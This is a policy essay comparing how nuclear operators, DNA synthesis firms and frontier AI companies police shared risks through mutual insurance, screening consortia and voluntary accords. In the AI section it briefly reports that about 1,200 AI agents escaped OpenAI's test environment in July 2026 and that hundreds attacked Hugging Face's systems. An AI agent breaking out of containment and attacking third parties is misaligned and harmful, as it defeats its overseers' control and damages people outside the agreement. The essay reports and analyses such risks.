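The figures are weaker evidence about catastrophes. American companies have run about 100 reactors for more than 45 years since Three Mile Island, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years, without another meltdown. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could be as high as one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years with 95 reactors.

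The industry has had at least one serious near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Shortly before, the NRC had placed the plant in its top category for performance. INPO, which had been inspecting American plants for more than twenty years, did not prevent the damage either.

### What the state supplies

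The laws that govern INPO's members also shape how they treat one another. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes nuclear insurance as a partnership among the federal government, insurers and power companies that made commercial nuclear power possible.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the centre of that partnership. It makes reactor owners responsible for all the damages that courts award to the public after a nuclear accident, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. In return, it limits how much they have to pay. The current amounts, from Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), are:

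| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress approves more | Not fixed |

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, provides the first layer of cover for harm to the public, whereas NEIL covers the owners' own plants. The pool inspects each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that these surcharges broadly match the judgements of INPO and the NRC. The article also considers a mutual insurer for AI developers.

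The second layer is compulsory mutual insurance. An owner of ten reactors could owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Devanney's explanation for INPO is therefore much more convincing for today than for 1979. Owners pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

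Supporters of the act point out that victims have a secure source of money and may get it quickly. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers asked them to return whatever they did not need, and the families sent back several thousand dollars.

A much larger accident would exhaust the fund. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, over five times the American limit for a single reactor. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the limit for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion, little more than half the cost. The Japanese government had to provide money. In the United States, Congress would decide whether to pay the rest and where to find the money. Until it did, the victims would bear the uncovered loss, because every American property and liability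 policy excludes nuclear accidents.

The state also decides who may run a reactor. The NRC (2026) issues licences, inspects plants and enforces its own rules, although it is now streamlining its work under new executive orders and legislation. When Taylor and Wolak wrote, it had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion, around ten times INPO's. INPO has sometimes persuaded owners to shut a plant or delay restarting it, but only the NRC can order them to.

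The NRC's power mattered at Peach Bottom. In March 1987, before INPO's panel forced out the managers, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because control-room operators were sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric could not restart it without the NRC's permission, and every month of delay was expensive. The company's directors might have resisted INPO longer if the plant had still been running.

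Trout cites a later article by Rees and Neil Gunningham to argue that a standing threat of government intervention can make private regulation more effective. For example, a nuclear executive who thinks his peers are too strict may still prefer their oversight to the NRC's.

### Whether a free market would have insured the plants

Bradley sees the Price-Anderson Act's limit on liability as a subsidy that a free market would not grant. He wants Congress to repeal the act and end the NRC's role in civilian nuclear power. INPO would then oversee safety, and owners would buy private insurance or put their own capital at risk. Investors would have to judge whether a plant was safe enough to finance.

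The original terms of the act support him. In 1957 a government study estimated that a major accident at a 200-megawatt plant thirty miles from a city could kill several thousand people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million. Congress added up to $500 million of public money and limited the owner's liability to the combined $560 million. The government charged $30 per megawatt a year for its coverage, or $6,000 for a 200-megawatt reactor. At that price, it would have broken even only if accidents at such a reactor used up the $500 million no more than once in about 83,000 years.

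A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from private insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the leading official estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 NRC study compared the estimates with the record of events, and the insurers' was closer. This is good evidence for the libertarian claim that people with money at stake may judge a risk better than officials do.

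Reactor owners have since replaced the public money with their own second layer, except for reactors under 100 megawatts, which the government still backs up to a total liability of $560 million. For large reactors, the remaining subsidy is the limit on liability. Its value depends on how rare the worst accidents are. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $90 billion of damage. The owner does not have to cover the $73.7 billion above the limit, which amounts to an expected loss of about $7.4 million a year. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time, this comes to about 93 cents per megawatt-hour, or 3 per cent of the average generating cost of $30.92 that Bradley gives for 2022. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the subsidy would be 30 per cent of that cost.

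Defenders of the act reply that private insurers would not have covered the risk, so no plants would have been built without the liability limit. Trout reports that utilities largely refused to enter the business without affordable insurance. The Congressional Research Service calls the limits crucial to establishing the industry, and the companies still consider them a prerequisite for building new reactors. Insurers have grown more confident since 1957, but the maximum they will cover has hardly risen after inflation. That maximum, $500 million, would pay for about 0.5% of the damage at Fukushima.

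Bradley accepts that the insurers fell short, but he thinks that was a reason for the country to wait. Companies could have settled on fewer designs while insurers learned more about the risk. His position is consistent, and it implies that a free market might have restricted nuclear power in 1957 more severely than Congress did.

But an uninsured company could still have decided to build. Even without the limit, it could not have paid for damage beyond the value of its assets, and it could have put less at risk by placing each reactor in a separate company with little else to lose.

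Repeal would also end the compulsory second layer. The owners might replace it by contract, since there are few of them and they already own an insurer together. The safest companies would have a reason to stay out, though, because under the present rules every company pays the same amount per reactor however well it runs its plants. If they stayed out, the fund would be smaller and the remaining companies would face larger bills.

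### Conditions that helped the companies police one another

In 2010 INPO had a manageable 26 members, which operated all 104 American reactors. One of them, Exelon, produced about a fifth of the country's nuclear electricity. A company of that size would bear roughly a fifth of any industry-wide loss, so it has good reason to pay for inspections even if others contribute little. In Caplan's terms, its pressure on a careless competitor is largely self-interested, unlike a boycott over the vial.

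The small number of companies also makes embarrassment effective. Their executives can all fit in one room, and because they meet every year, they care what the others think of them. It would be much harder to shame the owners of the ten thousand protection agencies that Friedman imagined, since most of them would never have met.

INPO also knows where every plant is. A company cannot run a nuclear plant in secret, because the plant is enormous and needs cooling water, a grid connection and fuel that the government controls. Companies can still hide smaller problems for a while, such as a worn valve or a tired operator.

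The companies share a reputation because the public tends to judge nuclear power as a whole. After Fukushima, several European governments decided to abandon nuclear power, although the accident had happened in Japan. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking. People regard banks as essential to the economy, so one bank's failure is unlikely to make the public close the others, and banks have less reason to inspect one another.

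The last condition is that no company can legally operate outside the system. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but a company that left would lose its insurance from NEIL. It would have no other supplier for the $1.06 billion of cover that federal rules require at each site, and it could not legally run its reactor without it. As with Hanson's compulsory backers, private firms decide what counts as careful, and the state makes sure that everyone deals with them.

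A group that can shut a company out could abuse that power, as Cowen warned about protection agencies. Nuclear companies would gain less from such abuse than most companies, because gas and coal plants sell the same electricity and would take their customers if they raised prices. INPO also operates under the NRC, the courts and the antitrust laws, whereas a network of protection agencies would have no higher authority over it.

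## Voluntary screening by DNA synthesis companies

Like reactor owners, DNA synthesis companies face a shared danger, and the largest of them have agreed on common precautions. But unlike an American reactor owner, a synthesis company can stay outside the agreement and keep selling.

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, tests and cancer treatments. A few orders could be dangerous because a virus is little more than a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and skilled scientists can build some viruses without a natural sample. They first did so in 2002, at a cost of $300,000. The equivalent material now costs less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

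In the example of the town, a supplier could keep the neighbour from getting the DNA by refusing his order, even if the neighbour had not signed the town's contract. IFP compared more than 200 other possible intervention points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order shows who the customer is and which sequence he wants, whereas a pipette order shows who he is but not what he plans to make.

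### The International Gene Synthesis Consortium

EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA in 2006. In 2009, Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a Harmonized Screening Protocol.

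The founders' announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, commits members to comparing the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one international sequence database. Members also check customers. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the American synthesis company Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if a sequence causes concern, the company that received the order investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

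The consortium had 23 members in 2022. By June 2025 it had 40, from 10 countries, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025), a presentation from the synthesis company Twist Bioscience. Members meet monthly to exchange news and worrying experiences, and they share a form for reporting suspicious orders.

To join the consortium, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that the consortium does not require another test afterwards. INPO, by contrast, inspects every nuclear plant repeatedly. A synthesis company that began screening less carefully could therefore remain a member for a long time before the others noticed.

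The best-known estimate of the consortium's market share, 80 per cent, dates from its founding. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) gives it as the five founders' share of the synthetic DNA market, while GEN, another biotechnology news outlet, gives it as their share of all synthesised genes. A share of sales could differ considerably from a share of genes if some companies charge more than others. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that the consortium represents the majority of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

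The share of companies is much smaller. IFP counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide, so the 40 members make up at most a fifth. Capacity better measures how much ordinary trade the protocol covers, but someone looking for a careless supplier needs only one, and it may be small.

### Who pays for screening and who benefits

Comparing sequences with a database is cheap and can be done with free software. Checking customers costs more, because someone has to look up their institutions, publications and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. If a company expects a $20 profit on a first small order, the human check takes 70 per cent of it and the AI-assisted check about 6 per cent. Screening also delays some orders and occasionally leads a company to refuse one.

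A company that skips screening can sell DNA more cheaply and deliver it faster than rivals that screen. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, call this a collective action problem. Nearly all the benefit of preventing an outbreak goes to people outside the company that screens. Without good records, investigators would also struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker, so the threat of a lawsuit gives careless companies little reason to change. And nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, which makes the danger easy to dismiss.

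IFP cites analyses estimating that compulsory screening in the United Kingdom would bring society £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. For screening to pay for itself, an average company would have to capture about 29 per cent of the benefit its screening brings. No synthesis company captures anywhere near that share, because most of the benefit is lives and economic output that other people would otherwise lose in a pandemic.

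The founders still had some reasons to act. A scandal at one company could bring suspicion on all of them, as Three Mile Island did for reactor owners. Forming a group also reduced the commercial risk of screening. A company that screened alone could lose orders to every competitor, but once the five largest had adopted the same checks, none could lose business to the other four by screening. If they really had 80 per cent of the market, only the companies in the remaining fifth could undercut them. A vice president of GenScript said at the time that real gains in biosecurity required companies to harmonise their practices.

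This reasoning weakens as the market grows and prices fall. New companies have not been through a scandal, and a small company has little stake in the industry's reputation. Gammack calls the consortium's system useful but "largely an honor system".

### Companies and machines outside the consortium

Some non-members screen voluntarily, but the protocol does not oblige them to. About a third of gene-length providers are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. The consortium includes Chinese companies, so membership does not follow national borders. A government, however, can require screening only of companies that operate or sell in its territory.

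DNA made on benchtop synthesisers is harder to screen. These machines make DNA in the customer's laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence unless the machine itself checks each job. A manufacturer can screen the buyer at the sale, but someone else may be using the machine years later. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that as far as they know, nobody works full time on securing these machines.

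According to IFP, one public study and several unpublished ones found that screening across the industry is inadequate against a determined attacker, though people have disputed the public study's methods.

IFP nevertheless argues that screening can deter an attacker who does not know which companies do it, contrary to the common view that one careless company undoes everyone else's work. If only the 40 consortium members screened, and 90 per cent of them recognised a dangerous order, an attacker who picked one of the 200 companies at random would have an 18 per cent chance of meeting an effective check. If 80 per cent of companies screened equally well, which is IFP's target, the chance would be 72 per cent. A careless supplier is dangerous mainly if the attacker can find it, unlike the non-signers in the earlier arithmetic.

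IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison is too favourable, because a professional thief steals many cars and will probably take a protected one eventually, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once and may not care about being caught afterwards. In IFP's own model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent makes almost no difference, and the gains become large only above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP concludes that voluntary growth will not be enough. Employees of Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to secure synthetic DNA, wrote the analysis and have a stake in the subject, but their conclusion also fits two decades in which many companies stayed outside the consortium despite official encouragement.

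### From voluntary guidance to conditions on public money

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the American government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, and revised it in 2023. The consortium's protocol closely resembled this guidance, so member companies had little to change. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring both.

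In April 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework required anyone who took federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that followed it, but it still did not order every company to screen. Buyers had to start checking their suppliers in late April 2025, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. A supplier could satisfy buyers by declaring that it complied, as Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* does in a few sentences.

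On 5 May 2025, just over a week after buyers' duties began, a new executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, a stricter stage of the old framework was due to require suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to screen for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they did not resemble a known threat. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised for this change.

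The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, describes a much firmer version of the same condition:

- Recipients of federal life-science money may buy only from certified suppliers, which must check customers, screen all but the shortest sequences and keep records for at least eight years.
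- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will verify the screening software and test suppliers, so a company's own declaration will no longer be enough.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

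The policy comes into full force in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president can change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money it needs. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. She also notes that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

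Other rules would also cover private buyers. On 30 September 2026, California enacted a law covering every synthesis company and machine manufacturer that produces or sells in the state, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each day of a violation, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The law requires them to follow the September 2024 version of the federal framework, which the federal government replaced five weeks after the law passed. California's suppliers may therefore have to meet the old federal standard for some customers and the new one for others.

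In Congress, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require providers to screen orders and customers, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports. A House bill followed in August. The position in December 2026 is:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House policy | Recipients of federal life-science money, and their suppliers through them | Issued, with full force in October 2027 |
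| California law | Companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state | Enacted, and ordinarily in force from January 2027 |
| US Senate and House bills | Synthesis companies, whoever their customers are | Not passed |
| New York bill | Synthesis companies and equipment manufacturers | Passed by the Assembly in March 2026 and sent to the Senate |
| EU Biotech Act | Synthesis companies in the EU market | Proposed |
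| UK screening requirement | Synthesis companies | A government priority, not yet a duty |
| New Zealand legislation | Synthesis companies | Introduced |

No American federal law requires every synthesis company to screen its orders. The only nationwide requirement is a condition of federal research funding, and the government is phasing in the new version of it.

### Why careful companies want a law

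Many synthesis companies would like a law of this kind. Gammack observes that synthetic DNA providers ask the government to regulate them, which companies do not usually do. He writes as a consortium insider and complains that a company that follows the consortium's protocol may lose an order to one that does not. He wants a single federal standard with audits and penalties, because companies could easily avoid a patchwork of state laws. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market. In June 2026 researchers, technologists and former officials asked legislators for the same thing in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

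A libertarian has good reason to be suspicious when established companies ask for regulation. If certification cost a supplier $50,000 a year, for example, that would be 0.05 per cent of sales for a company that sells $100 million of DNA and 5 per cent for one that sells $1 million. The large company could welcome the rule because it would drive out the small one. Cowen had a similar fear that established protection agencies would exclude newcomers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry capture of the rules among the risks of American policy, though she favours enforceable requirements.

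AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says that compliant companies would gain a competitive advantage and others would lose access to the world's largest synthesis market, which does little to ease the suspicion that a screening law would serve the incumbents. But if screening protects everyone and only some companies pay for it, the others have an unfair advantage, and a law that makes all of them pay would remove it. Free screening software and cheaper customer checks would help small companies most, and whether a law served safety or the incumbents would depend largely on the cost of certification.

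The companies' request also counts against the strongest version of the private alternative, because they built the voluntary system and know it best. They could have tried to expand it by tightening the consortium's tests or refusing to deal with outsiders, but a synthesis company usually does no business with its competitors, so it has none to withdraw. Protection agencies need one another to settle disputes and reactor owners need a shared insurer, but a careless DNA supplier can operate without other suppliers' cooperation as long as it has customers.

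### Buyers who refuse unscreened suppliers

Customers can therefore put pressure on a careless supplier where its competitors cannot. A university or drug company can write into its contracts that it will buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. Such contracts are voluntary, and they can influence companies that never joined the consortium, including foreign ones. An article on Twist Bioscience's website proposes preferential purchasing agreements of this kind. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists purchasing guidance from the University of California, which includes a sample form on which suppliers can declare that they comply.

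There is some evidence that such conditions work. IFP spoke to a provider in Germany that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers could get American research grants only if their supplier screened, even though American officials had no authority over the provider itself. Hopkins expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad in the same way, without a treaty.

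The pressure on a supplier to screen depends on how much profit it would lose by refusing. Suppose a company sells $10 million of DNA a year at a 20 per cent profit, and buyers who insist on screening account for $2 million of those sales. Refusing would cost it $400,000 a year, so it will probably comply if screening costs less than that. If those buyers account for only $200,000 of sales, it would lose $40,000 and might decide to do without them.

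The contract also has to cover other customers' orders. A university gains little protection if the supplier screens only the university's orders, since its researchers are probably among the least dangerous customers. NTI notes that the new federal policy does not require a supplier with both federally funded and private customers to screen the private orders, though some may do so for convenience. A private buyer could close this gap by requiring its suppliers to screen every customer's orders, and could send an auditor to check.

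It is less clear why a private buyer would insist on screening, since the buyer may pay a little more and wait a little longer for protection that everyone shares. A large drug company might do so to protect its reputation, particularly if checks cost only a dollar or two per customer. But the main examples so far rely on public authority. The German company's customers wanted federal grants, and a California law required one public university system to write purchasing guidance and asked the other to do so. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the condition on research funding but still asked Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded buyers.

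Even if every large buyer agreed to buy only from suppliers that screen, a separate market could remain for everyone else. Suppliers that screen would serve the universities and drug companies, and a few that do not would serve customers who want low prices, speed or privacy. An attacker would have to find a supplier that does not screen, and a public list of approved suppliers would make the search easier. IFP opposes such lists for this reason, but California's law requires suppliers to post their declarations online, and a laboratory that has promised to buy only from suppliers that screen needs a way to identify them.

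## Agreements and insurance among frontier AI companies

A DNA supplier can compare each order with a database of known pathogens, but the companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, often discover what a model can do only after training it. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Most ran an unreleased model. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, was not a party to any agreement OpenAI may have made about precautions.

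People who use downloadable models are a second group of outsiders. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, and often remove its safeguards, without dealing with the developer again.

### Paying everyone in advance

In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that AI developers buy what he called "apocalypse insurance". He starts from a principle libertarians would recognise, that a factory owner who fills a neighbour's air with lead dust should have to pay for the harm. Soares thinks someone who keeps the gains from a gamble and leaves strangers with the losses is stealing from them.

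Ordinary liability insurance can cover many such gambles. In Soares's example, a hundred people each have a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times what that person can pay. On average, one of them will cause the damage, and the group can cover it with a tenth of its combined wealth.

Insurance doesn't work for extinction. An insurer could sell a policy against it for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares would therefore have the developer pay everyone it endangers for the risk in advance.

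Suppose that people accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, which matches the $10 million per death that Murphy assumed. If the price rises in proportion to the risk, a developer that might kill all 8 billion people would owe:

| Chance of killing everyone | Payment per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800 trillion |

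The last total is roughly seven years of world output. A developer that expected a profit of $100 billion could afford to pay for a risk of at most 1 in 800,000. Counting the people who would never be born would raise the bill further, though Soares is unsure whether they should be counted. He would let developers borrow against the wealth their AI might create, but questions how much of it is theirs to offer. If a more careful company could deliver the same benefits a little later, the first company contributes only the value of having them sooner.

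The bill depends almost entirely on the estimate of risk. A developer who puts the chance at one in a million and a critic who puts it at one in ten disagree by a factor of 100,000. Soares leaves open how to settle this. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests a method for a related scheme, in which developers would pay the government compulsory fees according to their risk. The government would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert would give an estimate and predict the others' answers, and would earn a reward for an answer that proved more common than the group predicted. This gives experts a reason to be honest, but they can still be wrong about something that has never happened.

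Consent is just as hard to get. If the developer must pay each person's asking price, one person who refuses every offer can stop the project. If someone else sets the price, the developer buys the right to endanger people who never agreed to sell that right, which was Barnett's objection to Nozick.

Soares would prefer a world in which nobody would trade with a developer that refused to pay. But a company that sells chips or electricity to that developer earns a profit and bears only a tiny share of the risk, so in Caplan's terms the boycott would be altruistic. Soares doubts that people can organise one. He advocates a worldwide halt to AI development, enforced by states, until researchers understand much better what they are building. He calls governments a last resort and does not expect them to succeed, but he thinks alliances of states have sometimes worked, as with nuclear weapons.

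Without such an alliance, a developer that ignored the scheme would have lower costs than one that paid. The scheme might be more effective at limiting downloadable models. A developer could not bill a stranger who later removed the safeguards, so it would have to pay before publication for everything users might do. Many companies would then keep their weights private, although copies of older models would stay in circulation.

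### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Most AI accidents would leave survivors who could claim compensation. Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that frontier companies form a mutual insurer for these accidents, much as nuclear reactor owners did. They think courts are too slow and poorly equipped, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

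All three authors work in AI insurance. Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout is a research fellow. A company that sells AI insurance would probably benefit if developers had to think harder about cover. However, Trout completed his main research on the subject before joining, and the company did not fund it.

Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) describes an insurer that would charge each company a premium based on its risk and level of activity, with no single company controlling the board. This model predates nuclear power. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. A brick house also protects the houses next door. Its owner gains nothing from that,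 but an insurer that covers most of the street saves on claims across all those houses.

Safety research has the same problem. Suppose a new technique costs $300 million to develop and would reduce expected losses by $100 million at each of six companies. A company that developed it alone would lose $200 million, so none would do it. A mutual that insured all six would gain $300 million by funding the work.

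Insurance can also make companies more careless, which economists call moral hazard. If a company's expected harm is $100 million a year, insurance might raise it to $130 million. The insurer's inspections must then prevent more than $30 million of harm a year to make the public safer than it was without insurance. In his 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout finds that insurers have the greatest scope to reduce harm overall in catastrophes that hurt people who are not the company's customers. A developer already has a reason to fix a chatbot that gives bad answers, because its users will leave. It may lack that incentive when an attacker uses its model against a hospital that has never been a customer.

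Trout doubts that developers will arrange suitable cover by themselves. Smaller ones may be judgment-proof and so have little reason to buy it. Large ones can set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, which adds neither outside money nor an independent inspector. He therefore favours a narrow legal duty to insure against catastrophes, with a ban on using pure captives to meet it. His later article would first give the companies the chance to form a mutual. If they did not, the government could require cover and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint pool. That threat might persuade the companies to form the mutual.

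The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will set prices in ways that make AI developers safer. Evidence from cyber insurance partly supports them. Trout himself reports that after a breach, insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. The insurer faces a smaller claim, but the policyholder learns less about the weakness. Trout thinks only public policy can correct this, through disclosure rules and clearer liability.

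An insurer has better incentives than an inspector hired by the developer. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of American car insurers, which fund independent crash ratings and want them to be accurate because they pay for the accidents. The article concludes that the law should require AI developers to carry liability insurance.

But existing insurers are mostly trying to avoid AI risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A company called Verisk introduced standard wording for such exclusions in January, according to *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley, an insurer, proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG asked regulators for permission to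 exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so.

Insurers that file an exclusion don't have to include it in every policy. These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI rather than the companies that build it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover, while the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, says cover on the scale the developers want does not exist anywhere.

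Insurers particularly fear that one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a failure that spreads to all of a model's users. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could build up across different types of policy. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Allen argues that the government should help insurers return to the market, which he expects to speed up the use of AI.

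The insurers' withdrawal poses a problem for Robert Murphy's version of a stateless society. Murphy expected a refusal of insurance to stop a dangerous business, such as the shop selling nerve gas in his example. AI developers have failed to get the cover they want but continue to operate because investors and customers still deal with them.

The retreat also strengthens the case for a mutual, since developers can hardly buy the same cover elsewhere. But a mutual has only the money its members put in. If six companies each pledged $20 billion, the fund would hold $120 billion. That is twelve times the damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which was about $10 billion, but less than 1 per cent of the $16 trillion that Trout gives as the estimated American cost of the coronavirus pandemic. A disaster on that scale might also ruin the members' share prices just when they had to pay.

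Like reactor owners, frontier AI companies are few and share a reputation. They would be harder to inspect, though, because an engineer from a rival company might learn the secrets that make a model valuable. A utility could let an engineer on loan from another utility study its reactor without losing customers. The mutual could hire its own inspectors, but it would then lose some of the expertise that made peer review effective in nuclear power.

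AI developers would not have to join the proposed mutual, and those that stayed out would lose only its insurance cover. By contrast, a utility that leaves the nuclear mutual cannot legally run its reactors. Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, but not from those against boycotts. The mutual therefore could not arbitrarily turn companies away, and it might have trouble organising a boycott of those that stayed out.

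Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses shared residual liability, under which all the frontier companies covered by a legal regime would have to contribute if one of them could not pay for a disaster. They would then have a reason to monitor one another and perhaps to set up a mutual insurer. The shared liability would be compulsory, like the second layer of American nuclear insurance. It still would not control someone who runs a downloaded model. The mutual could charge members more for publishing weights, but that user would pay no premium and undergo no inspection.

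### The Joint Commitment and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also called an Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

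The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the document. It contains four layers of "controls and audits":

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
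- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The signatories also promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They add that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that little else binds the signatories. They "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only when they promise to meet. This reading slightly understates the promise, since the companies also say near the end that they are committed to the controls. But the document gives nobody the power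 to enforce these commitments.

The companies also keep wide discretion. They have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each can choose its evaluator and what to test. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall objects that a company faces no stated consequences for breaking its commitments. Another critic, Luiza Jarovsky, notes that the document does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls."

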